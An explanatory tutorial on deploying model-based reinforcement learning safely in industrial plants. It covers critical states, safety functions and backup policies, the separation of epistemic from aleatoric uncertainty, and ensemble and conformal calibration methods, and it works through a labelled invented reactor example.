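# Safe Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Industry: Predicting Critical States under Uncertainty

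## What is model-based reinforcement learning, and what is a critical state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions in which each decision affects the situations that follow. A program tries out actions, or studies records of earlier ones, and uses the results to learn a rule for acting well over the long run. Researchers have used it to play games, steer robots and fine-tune large language models. In industry, it could control gas turbines, chemical reactors and distillation columns, where better control saves fuel or raises yield and a bad decision can wreck equipment or injure people.

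In model-based reinforcement learning, the program first learns a model of how the plant responds to actions, then uses that model to find a rule for choosing actions. This appeals to industry because a bad action tried in the model doesn't damage the plant. But a model learned from a plant's history is usually least accurate in situations the plant has rarely been in, which include most of the dangerous ones.

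### States, actions and models

The *state* is the set of values that describe the plant at one moment. In the teaching example from *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), it consists of a temperature and a concentration. An *action* is a setting the controller can change, such as the flow of coolant. After each action, the plant moves to a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. (Process engineers tend to minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

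In symbols, the plant's response is

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The response $p$ is a probability distribution because the same action in the same state does not always have the same effect. In the example of Bloor and colleagues, high coolant flow takes the process from medium to low temperature nine times in ten, and the tenth time a disturbance leaves it where it was. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected *return*, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$, the sum of all future rewards $r$ with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

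Nobody knows $p$ exactly. A *dynamics model*, written $\hat p$, is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, learned from many triples of state, action and next state. A program can use this model to produce a *rollout*, a sequence of simulated future states. The program starts from some state, takes the policy's action, computes the model's prediction, treats that prediction as the new state and repeats. Small errors can build up because each prediction depends on the one before it.

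Model-free methods do not estimate $\hat p$. The best-known, Q-learning, estimates directly from experience how much long-run reward each action brings in each state. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), model-free methods need less memory and suit problems where a model is hard to build or store, but a learned model can be reused for a new task without new data. For example, if a product's price changes, an engineer can alter the reward and train a new policy on the old model. The paper also reports that model-based algorithms reach the best possible data efficiency in all three settings it studies, while standard Q-learning falls short in some regimes. This is encouraging for industrial plants but not conclusive, because the proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a reactor has a continuum of both. *A Survey of Reinforcement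 Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments that model-based methods perform better where interaction with the real system is scarce or expensive.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of using a learned model into four groups. Planning methods learn no policy and use the model to search for good actions at each step. Analytic gradient methods differentiate through the rollout to improve the policy. Value expansion methods use short rollouts to improve estimates of long-run reward. Dyna-style methods, named after the 1990 Dyna architecture, generate artificial experience with the model and feed it to a model-free learner.

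Chen and colleagues describe the usual approach as optimising the policy as if the learned model were accurate. The risk comes from this assumption. Frauenknecht and colleagues show a model that fits the real system well close to its training data but less well further away. They note that a learner typically exploits the inaccuracies, finding behaviour that earns a high return in the model and a lower one in reality. This is called *model exploitation*, and it happens without any malfunction, because searching for the highest predicted return favours behaviour whose return the model overestimates.

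### Why plants learn from old records

In *online* reinforcement learning, the program gathers its own data by acting on the system, so it must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot predict. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of past records, the *offline data*, that it cannot add to. Plant operators strongly prefer offline learning.

Experiments on an industrial plant can be expensive and can damage it. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, point out that experiments to collect new data often require a plant to stop production. These experiments also take a long time because chemical processes respond more slowly than robots do, and a maker of bulk chemicals on thin margins may be unable to afford the loss. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) drew on Siemens's work with gas and wind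 turbines to build a public test simulator, the Industrial Benchmark. In *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, they describe learning from an existing batch of data as common in industry because operators restrict exploration to avoid harming the system.

Old records cover a limited range of states because they were made while someone was running the plant properly. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), most chemical processes operate in or near a steady state. The better the existing controller works, the narrower the range of states in the records and the fewer the examples of wrong actions. Hein and colleagues reproduce this problem in one of their test settings, where the data come from a safe but suboptimal policy with little randomness and large parts of the state space never appear.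 Their easier setting uses 10,000 transitions under random actions, though they concede that hardly anyone would run a real plant that way.

Historical data may also no longer describe the present plant, for reasons that Himmel and colleagues list, including design changes, fouling, ageing equipment and shifts in operating regime. A long archive can therefore be less useful than its size suggests. A model trained on ten years of data from one operating point learns a lot about that point, although some of it is out of date, but very little about how the plant behaves fifteen degrees higher.

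### The layers of plant control

Engineers always add a learned controller to a plant that already has layers of controls, built up over decades. Its place in those layers determines much of the harm it can do.

PID loops are at the bottom. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller holds one measured quantity at a target value, the setpoint. It computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) reports that over 95% of process control loops use PID. The method is simple and robust, but it doesn't represent limits explicitly. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes*, engineers can enforce a maximum reactor temperature with a PID loop only indirectly, through careful tuning.

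*Model predictive control* (MPC) often works above the loops. An MPC controller uses a model of the process to plan a short sequence of actions, applies only the first, and then plans again from the new measurements. It checks limits explicitly over the whole planning horizon, which is a large part of its appeal in chemical engineering. MPC resembles model-based reinforcement learning, but Bloor and colleagues say the main difference is when the computation happens. MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computation beforehand and produces a policy that needs little computation to run. Above MPC, a scheduling or optimisation layer may choose setpoints based on economic factors such as electricity prices and demand.

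Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates control within normal operating limits from protection at the wider *safe* operating limits. In HSE's *Control systems*, alarms alert operators to departures from normal operation that need timely action. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will typically fail to respond correctly one time in ten, or perhaps one in a hundred with exceptional care over training and alarm design.

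The last automatic barrier before damage is the *safety instrumented system*, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves. When a measurement crosses its set point, the system trips the plant, meaning it forces the equipment into a safe state, for instance by cutting power, isolating a vessel or starting emergency cooling. According to ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, when temperature or pressure rises, an alarm first alerts the operator, and the safety instrumented system takes over if the operator cannot deal with the problem. Relief valves, dikes and emergency response come after it. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces much the same arrangement from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems.

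HSE wants the protective system to be independent enough of the control system that a single fault cannot disable both. It also asks designers to consider how often failures of ordinary control will require the protective system to act. For a control system without safety status, they may not claim a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or roughly one in eleven years of continuous running. A learned controller that drove a plant to its trip point every few months would break that assumption even if every trip worked.

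A learned controller usually sits above the PID loops and operates well within the limits that trigger a safety trip. Bloor and colleagues find that many projects keep the PID controller and augment it, for example by tuning its parameters. They also describe a hierarchy in which a learned policy sets economic schedules and an MPC layer below it enforces the constraints. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this approach on the Industrial Benchmark, in which reinforcement learning finds good operating parameters and a tuned PID controller applies them. Gu reports that the combination kept the performance of the best learned agent and the reliability of the classical controller, though only in simulation.

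Such arrangements limit the damage from a single odd action. They are less effective against a policy that raises the temperature setpoint slightly at each step, because each increase looks harmless and the PID loop carries it out.

### Critical states

How dangerous a state is depends on whether the controller can still turn back, so distance from the trip point is a poor measure of danger. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), a group centred on Siemens, made this precise in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* by reasoning backwards from damage. They were studying how a learning program could explore a real plant without breaking it.

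A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a chosen safety threshold $\tau$. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur, even though the plant may still look healthy. A state is *critical* if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All remaining states are *safe*.

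An action's class depends on what it can lead to. An action is fatal if it can cause a fatal transition, supercritical if it can lead to a supercritical state, critical if it does neither but can lead to a critical state, and otherwise safe. A *safe policy* takes only safe actions in safe states, and from any critical state it returns to a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition. Random trial and error is not a safe policy, since it will eventually pick an unsafe action.

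Hans and colleagues tested the scheme on BurnSim, a toy simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. Fuel $f$ changes by at most 0.05 per step, and humming $h$ follows

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ f_{t+1}/5\right).$$

When fuel is above 0.5, the humming can therefore grow at every step, and more fuel makes it grow faster. The reward is $4f^2 - \left((h - f/5)/5\right)^2$, and a reward below $-1$ counts as damage.

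The current reward can be misleading. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 2, the reward is about 3.1, well over twice the optimal policy's average of 1.166, but the turbine can no longer be saved. Even if the fuel is cut as fast as the rules allow, it stays above 0.5 and keeps increasing the humming, which rises to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and then 11.4, while the reward falls to 2.5, 1.4, −0.3 and −3.1. The fourth step is fatal because no fuel level permitted at that step can tolerate humming of 11.4. A slower cut only makes the humming worse.

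To keep a learner out of such states, Hans and colleagues use two components. The *safety function* estimates, for a given state and action, the lowest reward that will follow if the controller takes that action and then hands over to a *backup policy*. If the estimate lies below $\tau$, the action is off limits. The backup policy has the job of leading the plant back to familiar, safe ground. Where a plant already has a basic controller, that controller can play the part, provided that it really does act safely, which needs checking. Otherwise the backup policy has to come from data, and for this the paper alters the standard equation of reinforcement learning:

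$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. The usual equation adds up future rewards, but this one keeps only the lowest, assuming that the plant responds in the worst possible way and the controller then makes the best choices available. The difference matters because a policy that maximises total reward may accept one disastrous moment in exchange for many high rewards.

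The learner then started from a safe state and gradually widened the area it explored. It caused no fatal transitions in either of two experiments, and one standard learning method achieved the optimal average reward from both sets of data. The backup policy was a hand-written rule in one experiment and was learned from only 324 demonstrated transitions in the other. The learned policy was less safe, so the safety function ruled out actions sooner than necessary and the learner explored a smaller area.

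BurnSim has only two state variables and no randomness. The paper acknowledges that it does not resolve how to handle random dynamics, many dimensions, or errors in the safety function itself. The last of these seems the most serious, because the safety function is also learned from data and can be wrong exactly where it is needed.

Randomness also makes the definitions harder to apply. Hans and colleagues class an action as fatal if it causes damage with any positive probability. If a model contains Gaussian noise, whose tails never reach zero, then every action is fatal in every state and the classes no longer distinguish between actions. Bloor and colleagues use a requirement that still works with noise, $\mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t] \ge 1 - \delta_t$, which means that the state $x_t$ must stay in its permitted set $\mathbb{X}_t$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_t$. This requires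 choosing $\delta_t$. They also warn against the common shortcut of limiting the *average* number or size of violations, because it permits individual violations and process plants generally need the constraint to hold at every step.

A critical state may also be missing from the current sensor readings. In the Industrial Benchmark of Hein and colleagues, the controller observes six variables, although a full description of the state needs twenty. When one hidden variable reaches 1.2, it grows by 10% per step until it hits a ceiling, unless the controller changes its settings enough to reset it. In their sample run, this growth began around step 80, but the visible wear on the machine did not jump until around step 100, so the current readings did not reveal the problem for about twenty steps.

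### An invented reactor

One example will make the later methods easier to compare. The following reactor is invented, and its numbers describe no real plant.

A stirred vessel holds a reaction that gives off heat, and a jacket of coolant carries the heat away. The controller sets the coolant valve once a minute. The vessel normally runs at 95 °C, and the records of past operation cover 90 to 100 °C. Above 112 °C, even a fully open valve cannot stop the temperature from rising. At 120 °C, the safety instrumented system trips the plant, stops the feed and injects a chemical that halts the reaction.

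The figure of 112 °C comes from a balance of heat:

$$C \frac{dT}{dt} = q_{\text{reaction}}(T) - q_{\text{cooling}}(T, a),$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents, $T$ their temperature and $a$ the valve setting. Reactions speed up steeply as they warm, whereas cooling grows only in rough proportion to the temperature difference between vessel and coolant. With the valve fully open the two terms are equal at 112 °C. Above that the reaction wins, each further degree widens the gap, and the result is a thermal runaway.

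To classify the states, suppose also that with the valve shut, a temperature at or below 112 °C can rise by at most 4 °C in a minute, and that fully opening the valve reverses the rise at any temperature below 112 °C.

| Temperature | Class | What the controller can do | Past records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 °C | safe | correct any single mistake | plentiful |
| 100–108 °C | safe | correct any single mistake | none |
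| 108–112 °C | critical | recover, if it cools at once | none |
| 112–120 °C | beyond recovery | delay the trip, but not prevent it | none |
| 120 °C | trip | nothing; the safety instrumented system has taken over | none |

At 110 °C, shutting the valve for one minute may bring the vessel to 114 °C, so Hans and colleagues would call that action supercritical. At 106 °C, the same action brings the vessel to 110 °C at most. This does no immediate harm, but it moves the vessel from a safe state into a critical one, so a safe policy would avoid it. A safety function distinguishes these cases by tracing what each action eventually leads to. If the backup policy is full cooling, shutting the valve at 110 °C can end in a trip, while opening it reduces output a little.

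The trip limit is the wrong limit for the controller. A controller instructed only to stay below 120 °C might run hot to increase yield and open the valve fully at 118 °C, which is six degrees too late. The temperature keeps rising and the plant trips. The trip protects the vessel, but the batch is lost and the plant has used up a layer of protection that should seldom have to act. A reward that penalises only crossing 120 °C has a related flaw, because the penalty arrives some time after the decision that caused it. The controller has to treat 112 °C as its limit and start turning back before 108 °C, with some allowance for error on top.

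No instrument displays the 112 °C limit, so a person or a model has to predict it. The limit depends on how much reactant is in the vessel, how cold the coolant is and how clean the jacket is, so fouling will lower it over the years without changing the thermometer reading. The records stop at 100 °C, and in them opening the valve always lowered the temperature. A model fitted to those records may well extrapolate this pattern and predict that full cooling still works at 115 °C. A policy trained on that model would not learn to avoid 115 °C, and might learn to go there if the hotter reaction were faster.

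This ignorance is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More records would not remove the other kind, the *aleatoric* uncertainty of a fluctuating feed or a noisy process. Epistemic uncertainty is an imperfect guide to danger. The reactor is safe at 104 °C and critical at 110 °C, but the records cover neither temperature, so a controller that never left the recorded range would give up eight safe degrees to avoid four dangerous ones.

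## How does a learned model show what it does not know?

The invented reactor's records stop at 100 °C, below the 112 °C limit that its controller most needs to predict. A model fitted to those records will still return a prediction at 112 °C, in the same format as its predictions at 95 °C. To be useful for safety, the model must also return a measure of how far each prediction can be trusted. Several kinds of model do this, and in many tests their estimates separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones, but the estimates can also fail without any visible sign.

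### Why prediction is worst near danger

When a system is run well, its records have gaps like the reactor's. To imitate such gaps, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) collected 30,000 transitions from the Industrial Benchmark for *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Their policy steered two of the benchmark's three settings towards the middle of their range, between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

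A few records from dangerous states do little to improve the model's predictions there, because training usually minimises the average error over all records. Suppose 10 of 100,000 records come from dangerous states, and the model's error on them is 100 times its usual size. This raises the average error by only about 1%, so training does little to correct it, and an engineer who checks only the average would hardly notice.

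The dynamics may also change in kind, as the reactor's do at 112 °C, and records from 95 °C would not show this, however many there were. One bad prediction at such a point can do harm. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) compares a policy to a chain with a weak link, because a drastic error at a single transition can make the whole policy useless.

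### Separating noise from ignorance

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. If a reactor's temperature fluctuates by half a degree for reasons nobody can control, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the controller needs a margin of about a degree. If the model has no data on a state, the uncertainty is epistemic. A margin computed from the usual fluctuations is then useless, and either the controller should avoid that state or someone should collect data on it.

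A short calculation separates the two. The records never pin down one model exactly. Many settings of a model's parameters fit them about equally well, so let $W$ stand for one such setting, drawn at random from those that fit. Fix a state and an action, and let $y$ be the temperature one minute later. Under the model $W$, this temperature has a mean $m(W)$ and a variance $v(W)$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2 \mid W] = v(W) + m(W)^2.$$

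Averaging over $W$ gives $\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \mathbb{E}[v(W)] + \mathbb{E}[m(W)^2]$. The overall mean of $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[m(W)]$, and subtracting its square leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W[v(W)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_W(m(W))}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The law of total variance splits the variance of a prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the noise variance under each candidate model, averaged over the models. The epistemic part is the variance of the models' mean predictions, and it shrinks as new records rule out more of the models.

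Depeweg and colleagues derive a second version that uses entropy instead of variance. The epistemic part is the total entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy under a fixed $W$. This difference is the mutual information between $y$ and $W$. Entropy describes outcomes with two separate peaks better than variance does, but it is harder to estimate, and according to the paper the difficulty grows with the number of dimensions.

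Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016) show this in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, using 40,000 observations from a real gas turbine. They trained a network on the full set of measurements to stand in for the turbine, then gave the models under test only a small subset of its inputs, so the influence of the missing measurements looked like noise. Adding a thermometer to a plant could therefore remove uncertainty that more data from the existing sensors would not.

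### Three kinds of model

A *Gaussian process* makes predictions by comparing a new input with every stored record. The engineer chooses a function $k(x,x')$, the kernel, which expresses how closely the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. The variance of a prediction at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*) = \underbrace{k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

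where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of records, $k_*$ those between the new input and each record, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Close to the records, the subtracted term is large and the epistemic part is small. Far from them the subtracted term fades to nothing, and the variance returns to the value it had before the model saw any data.

This is the tidiest of the three methods, but it needs a lot of memory and computing time. The matrix $K$ has a row and a column for every record, so 100,000 records need about 80 gigabytes, and doubling the records multiplies the computing time by eight. Approximations reduce both but lose some accuracy. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends on where the records lie but not on the recorded outcomes, which do not appear in the formula. The usual kernels also assume that the system is about equally smooth everywhere,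 which is not true of the reactor at 112 °C.

A *probabilistic ensemble* consists of several neural networks. As Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it, each network trains on its own resampled version of the data and predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the next state. With $M$ networks whose average prediction is $\bar\mu$, the law of total variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

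Where records are plentiful, training leads all the networks to similar predictions. Elsewhere, their predictions differ because the networks started from different random weights and saw different samples. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a study of industrial image classification, reports that in early experiments with 5 to 15 networks, five were clearly better than one and using more than ten added little.

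*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method and aimed for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. One experiment trained ensembles only on photographs of dogs and then examined their confidence on pictures of other things. The paper also compared ensembles with MC dropout, which needs less computation because it uses a single network and switches parts of it off at random. The ensembles were considerably more robust than MC dropout, which could produce confident wrong answers.

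A *Bayesian neural network* is a single network that keeps a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single number. In the version that Depeweg and colleagues introduced in 2016, the network also receives a random input $z$, the latent variable, which stands for influences that no sensor measures:

$$y = f(x, z; W) + \epsilon.$$

The term $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Because $z$ passes through the network, it can have complicated effects, such as producing two clusters of outcomes. To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, the program draws a set of weights, runs the network many times with different values of $z$, and repeats this for many sets of weights. The epistemic part is the variance of the network's average output across sets of weights, and the aleatoric part is the average variance within a set.

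Training such a network requires an approximation, and a poor one gives the wrong split between epistemic uncertainty and noise. The method of Depeweg and colleagues has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. In 2018, the same group compared several values against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow reference method that they ran for 700,000 samples on each of two small problems. The two methods agreed well at $\alpha = 1$. At lower values, the network attributed more of the uncertainty to $z$, and the epistemic part vanished near $\alpha = 0$, which corresponds to the widely used variational Bayes method. A plant model with this defect would misclassify epistemic uncertainty as noise. Good predictions do not rule out the defect, since $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the best predictions on average in the 2016 paper.

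### The canoe and the waterfall

Both papers use a test problem called the *wet chicken*. A canoeist paddles on a river five units wide and five long that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the canoe gets closer to the edge, but a canoe that goes over returns to the start. If $x$ is the position across the river and $y$ the position along it, the next position is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + (a_y - 1) + v + s\tau, \qquad v = \tfrac{3}{5}x, \quad s = 3.5 - v,$$

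where $a_y$ is the paddling, between $-1$ and $1$, $v$ is the drift and $\tau$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$. When $\hat y_{t+1}$ exceeds 5, the canoe has gone over and both coordinates become zero.

With no paddling, a canoe in midstream at $x = 2.5$ and $y = 4.5$ faces a drift of 1.5 and turbulence $s$ of 2, so $\hat y_{t+1} = 5 + 2\tau$. Half the time it goes over the waterfall and lands at 0, and otherwise it ends up between 3 and 5. The average is 2, which is not a possible outcome. A standard Gaussian process has to fit a single bell curve to these outcomes. Depeweg and colleagues confirmed that theirs missed the two peaks near the waterfall, while the Bayesian network with latent variables captured them.

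The 2016 paper also shows that little can be learned about such a model from its average error. The log-likelihood below is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the observed outcomes, and higher is better. The policies for the gas turbine ran only on the network that stood in for it.

| Problem | Model | Squared error | Log-likelihood | Average reward of the policy |
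|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet chicken | ordinary network | 1.289 | −1.755 | −2.71 |
| Wet chicken | Gaussian process | 1.359 | −1.722 | −3.05 |
| Wet chicken | Bayesian network, α = 0.5 | 1.347 | −1.057 | −2.37 |
| Gas turbine | ordinary network | 0.160 | −0.868 | −0.65 |
| Gas turbine | Gaussian process | 0.492 | −2.663 | −0.64 |
| Gas turbine | Bayesian network, α = 0.5 | 0.192 | −0.746 | −0.41 |

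The ordinary network has the smallest squared error on both problems, but the Bayesian network led to clearly better policies, so choosing a model by squared error would have meant choosing the wrong one both times.

For the 2018 experiment, Depeweg and colleagues trained the Bayesian network on 7,500 random transitions and mapped its uncertainty over the whole river. Records were scarcest near the start of the river, on the side with the strong drift. Epistemic uncertainty was highest on the same side but at the other end, next to the waterfall. Depeweg and colleagues explain that a canoe at the start just bounces off the boundary, whereas one at the waterfall may be thrown back to the beginning, and a model needs more records to learn the more complicated behaviour. The map of total uncertainty did not show this pattern because it also includes the effect of turbulence, which is seven times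 as strong at one bank as at the other and remains however many records the model has.

They then used each measure to choose which new records to collect. In each of 150 rounds, the program picked five of 50 random candidates and retrained the model. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty led to a final log-likelihood of 1.18, against 0.57 for total uncertainty and −3.22 for a Gaussian process. The gap of 0.61 between the first two means that the true outcome typically received about 1.8 times the probability density. On another problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty followed the same pattern, the choice made almost no difference (−2.04 against −2.06). So separating epistemic from total uncertainty matters mainly when the noise varies from place to place, as it does in most plants.

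An alarm based on total uncertainty would keep sounding in states that are noisy but well understood, and operators would learn to ignore it. It could also fail to sound in a calm state that the plant has never been in. Counting nearby records is not a complete substitute, as the waterfall shows. These results come from a toy river with two coordinates, though, while a reactor may have dozens.

### Five networks and the certain set

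Suppose an ensemble of five networks models the invented reactor, and each network predicts a noise variance of 0.25 squared degrees. The valve stays at its usual setting, and the networks predict the temperature one minute ahead.

| | Near 97 °C | At 108 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions (°C) | 96.9, 97.0, 97.1, 97.2, 97.3 | 106, 108, 110, 112, 114 |
| Mean (°C) | 97.1 | 110 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
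| Epistemic variance | 0.02 | 8 |
| Total variance | 0.27 | 8.25 |
| Total standard deviation (°C) | 0.52 | 2.87 |

At 97 °C the squared deviations from the mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02. At 108 °C they are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which average 8. Epistemic uncertainty makes up 7% of the total in the familiar state and 97% in the unfamiliar one.

The individual predictions at 108 °C matter more than their mean. The mean is 110 °C, a critical state that full cooling could still rescue, but one network predicts 114 °C, which is beyond recovery. That prediction is wrong because this reactor cannot gain six degrees in a minute, but the network could not have learned that from the records.

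The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates variance by dividing by the number of networks, as the table does. But its sample code calls a library function that by default divides by one less than that number, which would change a variance of 8 to 10. A threshold chosen with one formula should not be used with the other.

The *certain set* turns these numbers into a rule. Frauenknecht and colleagues define it as

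$$\mathcal{E} = \{(s,a) : u_{\text{epi}}(s,a) < \kappa\},$$

the states and actions whose epistemic uncertainty $u_{\text{epi}}$ lies below a threshold $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the reactor at 97 °C with the valve at its usual setting belongs to the set, and at 108 °C it doesn't. Membership depends on the action as well as the state. If the operators have never shut the valve completely, shutting it at 97 °C may fall outside the set too. And like any measure of epistemic uncertainty, the set marks what is familiar, which is different from what is safe.

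The uncertainty in this definition need not be a variance. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, compare the networks' whole predicted distributions, two at a time, with a measure called the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence. They chose it because a computer can evaluate it exactly and quickly, whereas the comparison in the original ensemble method has no exact formula. When two networks predict the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, it reduces to

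$$D = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}.$$

The average over all pairs is 0.025 near 97 °C and 10 at 108 °C. Unlike the variance, this measure scales disagreement by the predicted noise. If the predicted noise variance at 108 °C were 25 instead of 0.25, the score would drop from 10 to 0.1. This drop is reasonable if the process really is that noisy, because a few degrees of disagreement would hardly change the prediction. But networks can also overestimate the noise in states they have no records of, which makes the score too low.

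Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose true dynamics they knew. The records formed a spiral in the space of positions and speeds, and the networks' disagreement was low in roughly the same region where the model was accurate. They use the low-disagreement region to decide where simulated experience is good enough to train a policy. Their argument assumes that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real system and that they have no common bias inside that region.

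### Checking the estimates against held-out data

An epistemic variance of 8 measures how much the five networks' predictions differ from one another. Checking whether the real temperature lies within three degrees of their mean, or within ten, requires data that the networks have not seen. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of outcomes fall inside its 90% intervals.

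An uncertainty estimate can rank states correctly and still have the wrong scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduces a learned dynamics model for robots and examines the uncertainty estimate of a follow-up. Errors and disagreement both grow in long simulations, which could alone make them correlate, so the paper compares predictions at the same number of steps. The correlation between disagreement and error never fell below 0.58 in these comparisons, so the ranking was sound, but the scale was wrong, as the title indicates. A good ranking is enough to choose the more familiar of two actions, but a safety margin in degrees also requires the right scale.

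*Conformal calibration* corrects the scale with held-out data. Set aside $n$ records that the model never trained on. For each one, compute a score such as

$$r_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat y_i|}{\hat\sigma_i},$$

the size of the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\delta$ is the acceptable error rate. The prediction for a new case is then the interval $\hat y \pm q\hat\sigma$.

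If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order, so the chance that it is no larger than $q$ is at least $1-\delta$. This argument does not assume a bell curve or a good model, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

For the reactor, suppose there are 99 held-out records and the acceptable error rate is 10%. Then $q$ is the 90th smallest score. With a calibrated Gaussian model, $q$ would be about 1.64 and the interval near 97 °C would be ±0.85 °C. If $q$ is instead 2.1, the model has been overconfident and the interval widens to ±1.09 °C.

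The same procedure can set the threshold $\kappa$. An engineer computes the epistemic variance for 999 held-out minutes of normal operation and sets $\kappa$ to the 990th smallest value. At most about 1% of future normal minutes will then fall outside the certain set. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calculation uses no data from dangerous minutes.

The 90% figure is also an average over all cases, so a model can meet it while failing in the cases that matter most. Suppose that of 10,000 held-out minutes, 9,900 are normal and 100 are unusually hot. If the intervals contain the outcome in 9,000 of the normal minutes and in none of the hot ones, coverage is exactly 90% and the model passes.

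Calibrating the hot minutes separately would reveal this, but it requires records of such minutes. With $n$ records, the method can guarantee coverage of at most $n/(n+1)$ with a finite interval. Twelve recorded excursions allow a guarantee of 92%, and a guarantee of 99.9% requires 999. The reactor's archive contains no minute above 100 °C, so the method cannot guarantee any coverage for those states with a finite interval.

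Consecutive minutes resemble each other, so 999 minutes from two days contain much less information than 999 minutes spread over a year. A new policy also changes which states the plant visits, so new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Adaptive versions of the method widen the intervals after misses and narrow them after successes. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines such an adaptive method with model predictive control and a mechanism that enforces safety limits. Adaptation suits gradual changes such as fouling but is weaker against a sudden runaway, because the intervals widen only after the model has been wrong.

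### When the networks agree and are wrong

Let $y^*$ be the true mean of the next temperature. The average squared error of the networks' predictions splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - y^*)^2 = (\bar\mu - y^*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

Disagreement is only the second part of the average error. The average error is at least as large as the disagreement, so networks that disagree strongly cannot all be right. But disagreement does not measure the error the networks share, $(\bar\mu - y^*)^2$, however large that error is.

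All five reactor networks could share an error because they learned from records in which opening the valve lowered the temperature. At 115 °C with the valve fully open, they might predict 112.8, 112.9, 113.0, 113.1 and 113.2 °C, while the real vessel heats up to 116 °C. The epistemic variance is 0.02, the same as at 97 °C, so this state and action would belong to the certain set. Yet the mean prediction is 3 °C too low, which gives a common squared error of 9. Adding more networks wouldn't help if they all learned the same pattern, and none of them can use a sensor that is missing from the data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that the accuracy of disagreement as a diagnostic depends on the ensemble that training happened to produce.

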